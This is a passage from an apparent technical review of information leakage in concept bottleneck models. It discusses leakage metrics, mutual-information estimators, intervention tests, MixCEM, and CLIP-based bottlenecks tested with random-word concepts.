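The matrix for the true values has 1.0 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else, so the two matrices differ by 0.3 in one cell. The OIS is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. If all six off-diagonal cells in the other matrix were 0.8, the OIS would be 2/3 × √(6 × 0.3²), or about 0.49.

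The same arithmetic biases the OIS upward. Suppose nothing leaks, but each of the six AUCs is off by about 0.05 because the probes were trained on a limited sample. Squaring makes every error positive, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the score comes out at about 0.08. With many concepts, the score approaches 0.10, twice the typical error.

This may partly explain why Parisini and colleagues found an OIS clearly above zero for hard models on every data set. These scores were about as high as those of the leaky models in the matched pairs. The OIS also varied a lot when they retrained the probes on the same model, and the resulting uncertainty was too large to distinguish the two models in any pair.

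The niche impurity score (NIS) measures leakage that is spread across several units. A probe predicts one concept from a group of units that excludes the concept's own. Suppose unit 1 also encodes a random bit r, and unit 2 also encodes whether r equals concept 3. Neither unit alone predicts concept 3, so the OIS does not detect the leak, but a probe that receives both units can predict the concept. An NIS of 0.5 means the groups contain no information about the other concepts, and 1 is the maximum.

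In tests by Parisini and colleagues, the NIS was high for every model, including hard ones, and in the matched pairs it tended to be higher for the model that leaked less. The NIS makes no comparison with the true values, so concepts that are correlated in reality raise it. This doesn't fully explain the high scores, because the NIS was also high on versions of dSprites and 3dshapes with uncorrelated concepts.

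Both scores are still used. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses them as its evidence that penalizing the information in the concepts reduces leakage. Its models had the lowest OIS and NIS in every setting, both with all the concepts and after some were removed. They also predicted the concepts more accurately, which can lower the OIS by itself because that score counts missing information as well as excess information. The method may well reduce leakage, but these two scores are weak evidence that it does.

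### Counting neighbours

Measuring CTL (the extra information a prediction carries about the label) and ICL (the extra information two predictions share) requires estimating mutual information. For two yes-or-no variables, counting how often each combination occurs is enough. Counting fails for soft concepts because almost every predicted probability is unique. Sorting the probabilities into bins makes counting possible, but the result then depends on the bin width.

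Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger estimator, which is based on distances between neighbouring data points. For a simple example, suppose the label has two values, species A and species B, with 500 photographs of each, and the model predicts "black wings" at 0.80 for one photograph of A. The estimator finds the three other photographs of A with the closest predictions and measures the distance to the third, say 0.004. It then counts the photographs of either species within that distance. If there are six, half are A, as in the whole set, so a prediction of 0.80 gives no information about the species. If there are only the three, all are A, and the prediction gives log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The estimator averages these values over all photographs, with a correction for small counts, to estimate the mutual information.

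The distance to the third-nearest neighbour shrinks where many predictions are close together, such as between 0.99 and 1, so the estimator can detect differences that fixed bins would hide.

Unlike CTL, ICL divides by the entropy of the model's predictions. These are continuous, and a continuous quantity has no fixed entropy in bits because every additional decimal place adds more. The estimate therefore depends on the estimator and the number of examples. Two models' ICL scores can be compared if both were computed on the same test set with the same code, but an ICL of 0.04 has no clear meaning by itself.

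Leakage is even harder to measure when concepts are represented by vectors. The estimators' error depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the information in a yes-or-no value from the information in a 16-dimensional vector would mix leakage with estimation error. For concept embedding models (CEMs), Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the subtraction and report how much information each vector contains about the label, as a share of the label's entropy. Among the CEMs they trained, this share rose with task accuracy, while concept accuracy did not. But no fixed value of the share indicates zero leakage, since even a vector that contained only the true concept would usually contain some information about the label.

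Training a model to reduce leakage requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the predictions, and estimates based on counts don't. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* places a small bell curve on every prediction and adds the curves up to estimate how common each value is, once for each class and once overall. The information is the average logarithm of the ratio of the class estimate to the overall estimate. The width of each curve is 1.06 · s · N^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the predictions and N is their number. For 1,000 probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.4, the width is about 0.11. At that width, curves centred at 0.80 and 0.90 share about two thirds of their area, so this estimate can understate a leak that the neighbour method would pick up.

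### Two classifiers and a subtraction

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional leakage I(y; ĉ | c) by training two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second also uses the model's concept predictions. If the second does better on test examples, the concept predictions contain information about the label that the true concepts lack.

Each classifier's loss on an example, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the first classifier gives that label a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8, their losses are 1 bit and 0.32 bits, so the example contributes 0.68 bits. The estimate is the average of these differences over the test set.

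This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier for a yes-or-no label is right 80% of the time. If it always gives its answer a probability of 0.80, its average loss is 0.72 bits, which is correct. If it always gives 0.99 instead, the loss is about 1.34 bits, more than the 1 bit it would get by giving each label a probability of 0.5. Makonnen and colleagues therefore calibrate both classifiers with temperature scaling, which divides the scores used to compute the probabilities by one constant and leaves the chosen label unchanged.

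The estimate of conditional leakage can be negative even though the true value cannot. Each classifier's average loss exceeds the true uncertainty because no classifier learns perfectly from limited data. The estimate therefore equals the true leakage plus the first classifier's excess loss minus the second's. The second classifier has twice as many inputs and can overfit more easily. In the smallest experiments, it had 350 training examples and up to 400 inputs. Makonnen and colleagues report negative values only in what they call the smallest setting, with 500 input features, and treat them as a sign of noise in the estimate.

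Leakage can also be overestimated. In the earlier example, the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, so the true concepts determine the label and conditional leakage is zero. A linear classifier cannot learn that rule from the true concepts, but it can use the distorted predictions, so the difference in its performance would look like leakage.

To find a suitable classifier, Makonnen and colleagues generated data with a controlled amount of leakage. They drew 500 or 2,500 random input features. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the rest supplied the extra information in the concept "predictions". The label depended on both. They computed the "predictions" with a formula instead of training an encoder. As b grows, more of the information belongs to the true concepts and less can leak, so the leakage estimate should fall. They tested 30 values of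 b and varied the number of examples, the number of concepts and the amount of noise.

XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each reduces the errors of those before it, showed the clearest decline and rarely gave negative values. It probably helps that XGBoost's training minimises the same logarithmic loss that the estimate uses. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. A random forest, which averages many separately built trees, often gave negative values, and its results barely changed with b. Makonnen and colleagues blame the forest's poor probability estimates and tendency to overfit.

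The test shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that the number of bits is right, because the experiment provides no true value to compare it with. The evidence is also entirely synthetic, as Makonnen and colleagues acknowledge. On CUB with all 112 attributes, the concept set is complete, so there is nothing for the measure to detect.

Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the leakage estimate by I(y; x | c), the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. In the three-number experiment with one concept missing, up to 0.5 bit could leak, so a leak of 0.4 bit would score 0.8. Estimating I(y; x | c) requires a third classifier that receives both the input and the true concepts.

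### Retraining on shuffled concepts

Park's test retrains a model on shuffled concept labels and needs no estimate of information. If 30% of the images have a concept but the labels no longer match the pictures, an encoder can do no better than predict 0.3 for every image. A head that receives the same values for every image must give the same answer each time, which is right for 1% of the images when there are 100 equally common classes. Any accuracy above 1% must come from information other than the meaning of the concepts.

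On CIFAR-100, the stochastic model's 5.0% had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs, so its leak is small and uncertain. The model with continuous scores kept its accuracy. Its concept scores should hardly vary between images when the labels are random, but it rescales each score to a standard size before passing it to the head, which probably magnifies tiny differences until the head can use them. Park also had to switch off this model's usual check for concepts it cannot learn, because the check would have discarded all of them.

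The test shows how much leakage a training method allows, not how much a particular trained model has. A model trained on correct labels may leak less, because its concepts already contain much of the information the head uses and distorting them raises the concept loss more. With shuffled labels and a concept that half the images have, moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average concept loss by only 0.02. Accuracy that falls to chance in the test also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on correct labels is free of leakage. A hard model that misses black wings more often in one species than in another leaks information about the species through these errors, but the errors disappear when the labels are random.

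*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* also assesses leakage, by comparing classifiers on the concepts least related to the label. Ragkousis and Parbhoo inspect decision trees.

### How the scores compare

Among the studies discussed here, only Parisini and colleagues directly compared CTL, ICL and the OIS. On each data set, they trained soft and logit models five times at each of six to nine values of λ, then correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. A good measure of leakage should be high for models whose heads do badly when given true concepts.

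| Data set | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-number data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
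| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the OIS in all eight settings. Its correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in all eight, compared with five for ICL and three for the OIS. ICL did worse than the OIS in three settings, though twice by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the results don't support the claim by Parisini and colleagues that both of their scores outperform the OIS on all data sets. ICL is the closer comparison because the OIS is also meant to detect leakage between concepts. The new scores have their clearest advantage on HAM10K, where the OIS had almost no correlation with the intervention score.

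Even CTL accounts for only about half of the variation in the intervention score on CUB (a correlation of 0.72) and about a quarter on the skin images (0.49). All three scores also did worse when the concepts were more strongly correlated, as real concepts often are.

Parisini and colleagues designed two of the three scores, and they also chose the test. Nothing suggests that they rigged it, and they have published their code, but an independent comparison would be worth more. Three features of the test probably make the correlations look better or worse than they should:

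- Changing λ changes both leakage and the response to true concepts, so anything that varies with λ will correlate with the intervention score. The comparison does not include concept accuracy, which would show how much a leakage score adds. The matched pairs help here, because their accuracies are almost equal.
- The method counts the uncertainty of each score against it. The low correlations of the OIS may partly reflect noisy probes, which averaging over more probes would reduce.
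- The intervention score is an imperfect yardstick, because a good response to true concepts does not rule out leakage. An independently trained head scores 0 whatever its encoder leaks, and a CEM with severe leakage can also score 0.

The intervention score may also penalise logit models for a reason other than leakage. A head that has learned from scores such as −5 and 5 could do badly on plain 0s and 1s because it has rarely received such values. If the true concepts were given to the logit models as 0s and 1s, some of the 0.301 in the first matched pair may not be due to leakage. The effect is not universal, since the logit model with λ at 5 on dSprites scored 0.000.

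CTL and ICL also passed a simpler test by staying close to zero for hard models on every data set. This is reassuring but limited evidence. If the researchers computed the scores on rounded predictions, they compared one list of 0s and 1s with another, so most of the estimator's errors would cancel. A soft encoder whose outputs are known to contain no extra information would be a more demanding test.

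### Available information and used information

An accurate leakage score can still mislead, because the prediction head may not use all the information in the concepts, or may use information that they lack. *Measuring What Matters* gives examples of both. Its task is to sort cartoon robots into two types determined by body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. In one version, the concepts cover only six of the ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots have feet that no concept describes.

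The paper computes CTL and ICL for four kinds of model on this version, using one training run each. It also runs a check that doesn't require estimating information. The check "corrects" a model's concept predictions by rounding them to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model considers present, so accuracy should stay the same if the predicted label depends only on that. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on the corrected robots, in percentage points.

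| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

ECBM scores near zero because it bypasses its concepts. It is an energy-based model, which learns a function that measures how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. It first predicts the label from the image and switches to the concepts only after a correction. CTL and ICL cannot detect this switch, but the 6-point loss when the model is given its own answers reveals it.

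By contrast, the ordinary CBM has a CTL about 30 times as high as ECBM's, but its accuracy does not change when the program rounds its concepts. Its head is a logistic regression trained on the true values, and it does not seem to use the extra information that the encoder provides.

The CEM falls in between. A probe trained on robots with the undescribed foot shapes predicted from the model's vectors whether their feet were pointed or flat, with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar shapes were between 30% and 90% accurate on the same robots, depending on the training run. The vectors contain the information, but in a form that a head trained on the familiar shapes can hardly use. A leakage measure based on a newly trained probe or classifier would count all of it.

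The CEM and ProbCBM scores also need care because both models pass vectors to the head. If the scores come from the concept probabilities, they don't measure what the head receives, and if they come from the vectors, the subtraction has the dimension problem described above. The own-answers check has a weakness too, because rounding removes the model's legitimate uncertainty along with any leaked information. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the head relied on more than the rounded concepts, but not how much of that was leakage.

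### What a sound report would contain

A useful report starts with the accuracy of several heads trained on the true concepts. This shows how much the concepts can explain and whether conditional leakage could be above zero. If the model is more accurate than the best of these heads, the difference needs an explanation.

The report should give each score's formula and estimator, the number of test examples, and the representation measured. That representation must be everything the head receives, including any vectors, side channel or direct path from the image. For joint models, the report should also give λ and the exact form of the concept loss.

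One leakage score is not enough, because CTL and the conditional measure miss different leaks. Scores for individual concepts are also useful, because they help in deciding which concepts to correct. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can be concentrated in some concepts, and that two models with very different totals can leak about equally through a given concept.

Every leakage score should be reported with a reference point, such as the score of a hard model trained on the same data, and an error range from several training runs. If a method trains a model to lower a particular score, as *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does with CTL, it should also be tested with a different score, because the model may have moved the information somewhere the first score does not measure.

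Finally, the report should show what the head predicts from the true concepts and from the model's own rounded concept predictions. Both checks require only the trained model and the test set. Parisini and colleagues come closest to this standard. They train heads on true concepts, score single concepts, repeat the training and test interventions. They do not estimate conditional leakage, which would have required two more classifiers per model.

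## Why can correcting a concept make the answer worse?

Correcting a concept helps only if the head predicts well from true concept values, and a head that has learned to use leaked information may not.

### Cats, dogs, fur and tails

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Every animal in the data has both, so the true concepts don't distinguish cats from dogs. With joint training, the model can still learn to tell them apart. For a cat, the encoder outputs 0.82 for fur and 0.78 for tail, and for a dog it outputs 0.78 for fur and 0.82 for tail. The head computes the probability of "cat" as σ(50 × (fur − tail)), which is σ(2), or 88%, for a cat and σ(−2), or 12%, for a dog. The model therefore classifies every animal correctly with 88% confidence. Its concept accuracy is also perfect, because every output is above 0.5.

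The table shows what happens when a person looks at a photograph of a dog and sets one or both concepts to 1.

| Correction | Fur | Tail | 50 × (fur − tail) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.82 | −2 | 12% |
| Fur only | 1 | 0.82 | 9 | 99.99% |
| Tail only | 0.78 | 1 | −11 | 0.002% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Correcting only the fur makes the model almost certain of the wrong answer. The correction adds no new fact, since the model already counted fur as present. But the head relies on a gap of 0.04 between two numbers, and the correction moves one of them by 0.22. Correcting only the tail makes the model almost certain of the right answer, also without adding a new fact. For a cat, correcting only the tail leads to the wrong answer instead. If a person corrects one randomly chosen concept per animal, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

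Correcting both concepts also leaves the model at chance, but for a different reason. The corrections remove leaked information that the true concepts never contained, so a head trained on the true concepts would have been at 50% from the start. The confident error after one correction comes from combining a true value with a leaky one, which never happened in training. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a suitable training loss can prevent harm from partial corrections.

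### Corrections on knees and birds

The first indications of this problem appeared in the paper that introduced interventions. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the ten clinical signs one at a time, in an order chosen on validation data. Most of their models improved substantially. The exception was a joint model with λ, the weight on the concept loss, reduced from 1 to 0.01. Replacing its predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased its error.

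Koh and colleagues also found that the independent model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but the most accurate after all ten. They point out that only the independent head was trained on true concept values. This explanation does not require leakage, since uncertain predictions differ from zeros and ones even when they leak nothing.

Another of their results suggests that leakage doesn't explain every disappointing correction. When they replaced the three-layer head with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was about the same. This also happened with independent training, where the head cannot have learned to use leaked information. They had no explanation, but concluded that the form of the head matters a great deal.

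On CUB, accuracy rose substantially only after the program corrected several groups of attributes. It chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. It also skipped any attribute not visible in the photograph. Correction again helped independently trained models the most.

### Replacing a score that has no maximum

The sequential and joint models on CUB pass logits to the head. No finite logit means certainty, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This keeps each replacement within the range the head has received, but the meaning of a percentile depends on how common the concept is. CUB's rarest attributes occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. If the encoder ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile for such an attribute lies at the border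 between birds that have it and birds that lack it, so "present" is set to about the lowest score of any bird with the attribute. For an attribute that half the birds have, "present" is set to a higher score than most of those birds get.

Koh and colleagues suspected that this makeshift rule was partly why joint models responded less well to corrections. To test this, they trained a joint model with the same λ whose head received probabilities. Its error before corrections was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections worked better. This result fits both their suspicion and the later finding that logit concepts leak more than soft ones, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

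Missing concepts make the problem worse. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested joint logit models on reduced concept sets for birds and other animals. Before corrections, these models were the most accurate of the ordinary CBMs, but they became less accurate as the program corrected more concepts.

### Corrections as a test for leakage

Leakage can make corrections fail, so Parisini and colleagues' intervention score, S_int, uses failed corrections to detect it. The score compares the model's own head with a reference head of the same design trained on true concepts. If it compared the model's head with 100% accuracy instead, it could attribute errors to leakage when the head is just too simple to learn the rule. The order of the corrections does not affect the score, because it uses only the accuracy after all of them.

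Suppose the cat-and-dog model has a third concept, "retractable claws", which is true of cats but not of dogs. Claws rarely show in photographs, so the encoder predicts them badly, and the head gives them no weight and uses the gap between fur and tail instead. A head trained on the true concepts would use the claws and reach 100% accuracy. The model's own head, given the same true concepts, stays at 50%, so S_int is 0.5.

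Poor performance under intervention is usually a sign of leakage, because a head that does worse when given the correct concept values has usually been relying on information those values lack. Havasi and colleagues' leaky soft models failed in this way. Parisini and colleagues describe the sign as having perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, meaning that a failure always indicates leakage but a success doesn't rule it out. "Perfect" is too strong, because a head trained on logits may fail only because the supplied values are on an unfamiliar scale. The supplied values can also be wrong for a particular photograph, since CUB's labels describe the species rather than the individual bird.

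The original version of the example, with only fur and tail, confirms the second half. The model's answers there depend entirely on leaked information, but S_int is 0 because its head and the reference head both score 50% on the true concepts. Accuracy does fall from 100% to 50% as the concepts are corrected, which reveals the problem, so it helps to check accuracy before and after each correction as well as the final score.

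The test gives one figure for the whole model, so it cannot show which concepts leak, or whether they leak information about the label or about each other. Measuring accuracy over a long series of corrections can also take a lot of computing time, particularly when a program has to find the most useful concept to correct next for each input.

### Why concept embedding models pass the test

Concept embedding models (CEMs) are the clearest case of a model that leaks heavily and still responds well to corrections. For each concept, the head receives a mixture of a "present" vector, v⁺, and an "absent" vector, v⁻:

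v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

where p is the concept's predicted probability. A correction sets p to 1 or 0, so the head receives v⁺ or v⁻ alone. But the encoder has computed both vectors from the photograph, and the correction leaves them unchanged.

In a CEM for cats and dogs, the "present" vector for fur might be (1, 1) for every cat and (1, −1) for every dog. The first number represents the fur, and the second shows which animal it is. Setting fur to 1 for a dog gives the head (1, −1), so the answer stays right. The correction preserves the leaked information here, but overwrote it in the ordinary model because a single number contained both that information and the concept.

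CEMs are also trained to handle corrections. During training, the program randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value, usually a quarter of the time. With CUB's 112 attributes, that is about 28 corrections per photograph if the program draws each attribute separately. The head therefore learns from mixtures of corrected and uncorrected concepts, so both are familiar at test time. Parisini and colleagues point out that CEMs usually respond only mildly to corrections without this training. They take this as a hint that the vectors may only weakly represent the concept's state.

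These random corrections can also cause alignment leakage, in which the vector for a concept's true state contains more information about the label than the vector for the opposite state. Parisini and colleagues call the first vector aligned. For a black-winged bird, the "present" vector for black wings is the aligned one.

To measure the effect, they estimate how much of the label's entropy each kind of vector reveals, as a share between 0 and 1 averaged over concepts, and compute

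alignment leakage = (I⁺ aligned − I⁺ unaligned) + (I⁻ aligned − I⁻ unaligned)

where I⁺ refers to the "present" vectors and I⁻ to the "absent" ones. Suppose "present" vectors reveal 0.9 of the label's entropy for birds that have the concept and 0.5 for birds that lack it, while "absent" vectors reveal 0.8 for birds that lack it and 0.6 for birds that have it. The score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It can range from −2 to 2, and 0 means that the aligned vectors are no more informative than the others.

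In a model with a high score, a correct intervention helps in two ways, by giving the head the right state of the concept and a vector with more information about the species. When a birdwatcher corrects "black wings" and the answer improves, much of the improvement may come from that extra information, though the birdwatcher would naturally conclude that the wings mattered.

The score was higher with more frequent corrections in training and a larger λ. But alignment leakage appeared on only two of the five data sets, so it cannot explain in general why CEMs respond well to corrections. Ordinary leaked information that remains after a correction, together with training with corrections, may be enough to explain it. In either case, a good intervention score is not evidence that a CEM is free of leakage.

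### When the photograph is unfamiliar

Leaked information that survives a correction helps only if it is reliable. Suppose noise in a photograph of a dog changes the fur vector from (1, −1) to (1, 3), and the head computes the probability of "cat" as σ(2u), where u is the second number. The model now answers "cat" with 99.8% confidence. A person who can see that the animal has fur can confirm it, but this doesn't change the 3, so the model still answers "cat". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It matters because an expert's help would be most useful when the image is poor, for example with an x-ray that is noisy but still readable.

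The models were trained on ordinary images and tested both on similar images and on copies with "salt and pepper" noise, which randomly changes up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum. A program then corrected the concepts in random order until all of them were right. The table gives the accuracy after the last correction, averaged over three training runs. The post-hoc CBM takes its concepts from an image network that has already learned the task, and its side channel gives the head extra information from that network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which an image-and-language model supplied 143 concept labels.

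| Data set | Model | Ordinary images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Soft CBM, joint training | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CUB | Post-hoc CBM | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| CUB | Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft CBM, joint training | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEM | 90.6% | 75.3% |

Before corrections, noise had reduced the soft CBM's accuracy on CUB from 71.0% to 14.4%. Accuracy recovered completely because, once every concept is set to 0 or 1, nothing from the photograph reaches the head. The same would happen with any image, however damaged, as long as the person still knows the right concepts. The 98.0% accuracy also shows that a joint soft model can respond very well to corrections on a complete concept set. The selected model had a λ of 10.

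The two post-hoc models provide the most direct evidence that the extra information causes the drop in accuracy, because they differ mainly in the side channel. With all concepts corrected, the side channel raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on ordinary photographs and lowered it by more than 33 on noisy ones. The standard deviations between runs were 7 to 10 points, much smaller than the loss on noisy photographs. On CIFAR-10, the CEM's vectors raised accuracy by about 1 point on ordinary images and lowered it by 14 on noisy ones.

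Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the inputs to the head of a CEM. Ordinary and noisy photographs formed separate groups, and stayed separate after the program corrected every concept.

From these results they derive a minimum standard for corrections, called bounded intervenability. If a person supplies the true values c_S of some set of concepts S, the model should do at least as well as an ideal classifier that knows those values and nothing else:

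E_test[ p̂(y | x, c_S) ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ]

The left side is the average probability the corrected model gives to the right label on the test images, which may be unfamiliar. The right side is the same average for the ideal classifier on ordinary data. If the left side is smaller, the model would do better to ignore the image and use only the concept values the person has entered. In practice, a small network trained on true concepts, with a random quarter of them hidden, approximates the ideal classifier.

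### MixCEM, a gate on the leak

Blocking all leakage would satisfy this standard, but it would also lower accuracy wherever the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore propose MixCEM, a version of the CEM that reduces the leak when the image seems unfamiliar. Each of its vectors has two parts:

v⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

The global part g⁺ is the same for every image, so it can represent only the concept, while the residual r⁺(x) depends on the image and can leak. The "absent" vector has the same form. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability p. If the model predicts black wings at 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the residual gets through. At 0.7, only 12% gets through, and at 0.5 none does. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions are much less certain on noisy images. After training, a calibration step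 on validation data adjusts the probabilities to better reflect the model's real uncertainty.

The loss has three terms:

L = L_Y(f(v), y) + λ · L_C(p, c) + λ_p · L_Y(f(g), y)

The first two are the task and concept losses of an ordinary joint model. In the third, g contains only global parts, which the program selects according to the true concepts, so the head is also trained on fully corrected, leakage-free input. This resembles independent training, except that the same head also learns to use the residuals. Training also drops residuals at random, and at test time the model averages its predictions over 50 random selections of residuals.

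The largest improvement came on a set of photographs of 50 animal species, with only 9 of the original 85 attributes. MixCEM's accuracy was 88.7% on ordinary images and 16.7% on noisy ones. Correcting all nine concepts raised these to 98.0% and 83.7%. On the noisy images, corrected MixCEMs were up to 48 percentage points more accurate than CEMs. MixCEM also responded better than CEMs to corrections on blurred, shrunken and rotated images. On ordinary images without corrections, it was at worst about 2 points less accurate than a CEM.

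The gate solves only part of the problem. The 83.7% is still 14 points below the result on ordinary images, and the 16.7% shows that MixCEM depends on human corrections as much as other models do. MixCEM also fell below the minimum standard on CIFAR-10 and at some stages of correction on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels. With every concept corrected, MixCEM reached 62.5% on noisy CelebA images and ProbCBM reached 63.0%. Full correction gives ProbCBM fixed vectors that do not depend on the photograph, so MixCEM's residuals seem to have brought no benefit there.

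A gate controlled by uncertainty also has an obvious weakness, since a model can be confident about an unfamiliar image. Koh and colleagues' TravelingBirds data set tests this by pasting each species onto one type of background in training and a different type in testing, so leaked background information becomes misleading while the bird stays clear. With an incomplete concept set, MixCEM still did better than the other models, and when all concepts were correct, it beat the next-best kind of CEM by more than 10 points. With the complete set and no corrections, however, ordinary soft CBMs and ProbCBMs were more accurate on the new backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think constant concept representations help because they prevent information unrelated to the concepts from reaching the head. If so, the global vectors may matter more than the gate for this kind of change.

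Another of their experiments shows that a good response to corrections reveals little about a model's own concepts. They trained MixCEM on a reduced set of CUB attributes with λ set to 0, which removed the concept loss. As expected, it predicted the concepts less well, but its accuracy still rose strongly when the program supplied the true ones. The third term of the loss had trained the head to predict the species from true concepts, whether or not the encoder could detect them in a photograph.

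## Do bottlenecks built from image-and-language models leak too?

Most data sets have no concept labels, so many recent CBMs take their concepts from large pretrained models instead. A researcher asks a language model such as GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each class, and collects short phrases such as "red breast" from its answers. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images with matching text, then converts the photograph and each phrase into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. The score for phrase i is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

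s_i = cos(V, T_i)

where V is the embedding of the image and T_i that of the phrase. A head, usually linear, learns to predict the class from the list of scores.

LaBo and the post-hoc CBM pass these scores straight to the head. The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) starts from a separate image network and learns a linear layer whose outputs imitate CLIP's scores. VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, uses a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The concept counts as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence, so the encoder learns from 0/1 labels generated by the detector.

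### Scores without a true value

All these designs are sequential CBMs with continuous concepts, so the head can learn to use small differences between scores, as in the earlier experiments on digits. In LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, the scores are also unbounded, like logits. The model that kept its accuracy in Park's test with shuffled concept labels was an LF-CBM.

A CLIP score is also hard to round or correct, because no particular value means "present". Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, describe a bowling scene that scores 0.30 for "ten-pin setup" and 0.16 for "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. Anyone correcting the second score has to decide how low it should be. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, move a wrong score by 0.03, a step size they chose empirically.

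The score may not even depend on whether the concept is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept. On CUB and a set of monument photographs, the two groups had almost identical average CLIP scores, and the image without the concept scored higher 40 to 50% of the time. If a score follows the class regardless of what the photograph shows, it contains information about the label that the concept's true value lacks.

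That information is hard to measure, because CTL, ICL, the OIS and conditional leakage all compare predictions with true concept values. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) points out that the lack of true values also makes leakage much harder to reduce. Researchers have worked around the problem by testing meaningless concepts or by using data sets that have labels.

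*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* tries a third approach, removing the concepts that contribute most to LaBo's predictions on CIFAR-100. The paper's hypothesis is that accuracy will fall quickly in a model with little leakage, and slowly if the information is spread over many unrelated scores. Accuracy did fall slowly in a comparison model with purely random concepts. But a slow fall can also happen when several good concepts describe the same feature, so this test cannot distinguish leakage from harmless redundancy.

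### Random words as concepts

Yan and colleagues ran the original random-word experiment on CUB. They made each meaningless concept from one to five random English words, and compared these phrases with bird attributes from GPT-3. With 512 concepts, the random phrases classified the birds as well as the attributes did. With 256, accuracy was only slightly lower, but with 64 it dropped sharply.

CLIP can also classify images without a trained head, by comparing each image with descriptions of each class. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found that giving every class the same randomly chosen descriptions lowered average accuracy only from 58.56% to 58.16%. The paper attributes this result to averaging over many descriptions rather than to leakage.

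Wang and Paschke repeated the random-phrase test on more data sets. The table compares a flat CBM (one with a single concept layer) using random phrases, the same kind of model using LaBo's concepts, and a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. UCF-101 contains still frames of human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects.

| Data set | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Linear probe |
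|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

On ImageNet-1K, the choice of concepts makes practically no difference to accuracy. On CUB, LaBo's concepts still score 13 points higher than random ones, so their meaning matters there, at least with 400 concepts. But random phrases achieve most of the accuracy on both datasets, so high accuracy alone is poor evidence that the concepts are good.

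Another comparison by Yan and colleagues may also reflect leakage. They trained linear classifiers on the 312 original CUB attributes and got 47.4% accuracy with human yes-or-no labels and 52.6% with CLIP scores. They attribute the gap to noise in the human labels, which is probably part of the reason, but continuous scores can also carry information about the species that yes-or-no labels cannot.

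### Why meaningless phrases are enough

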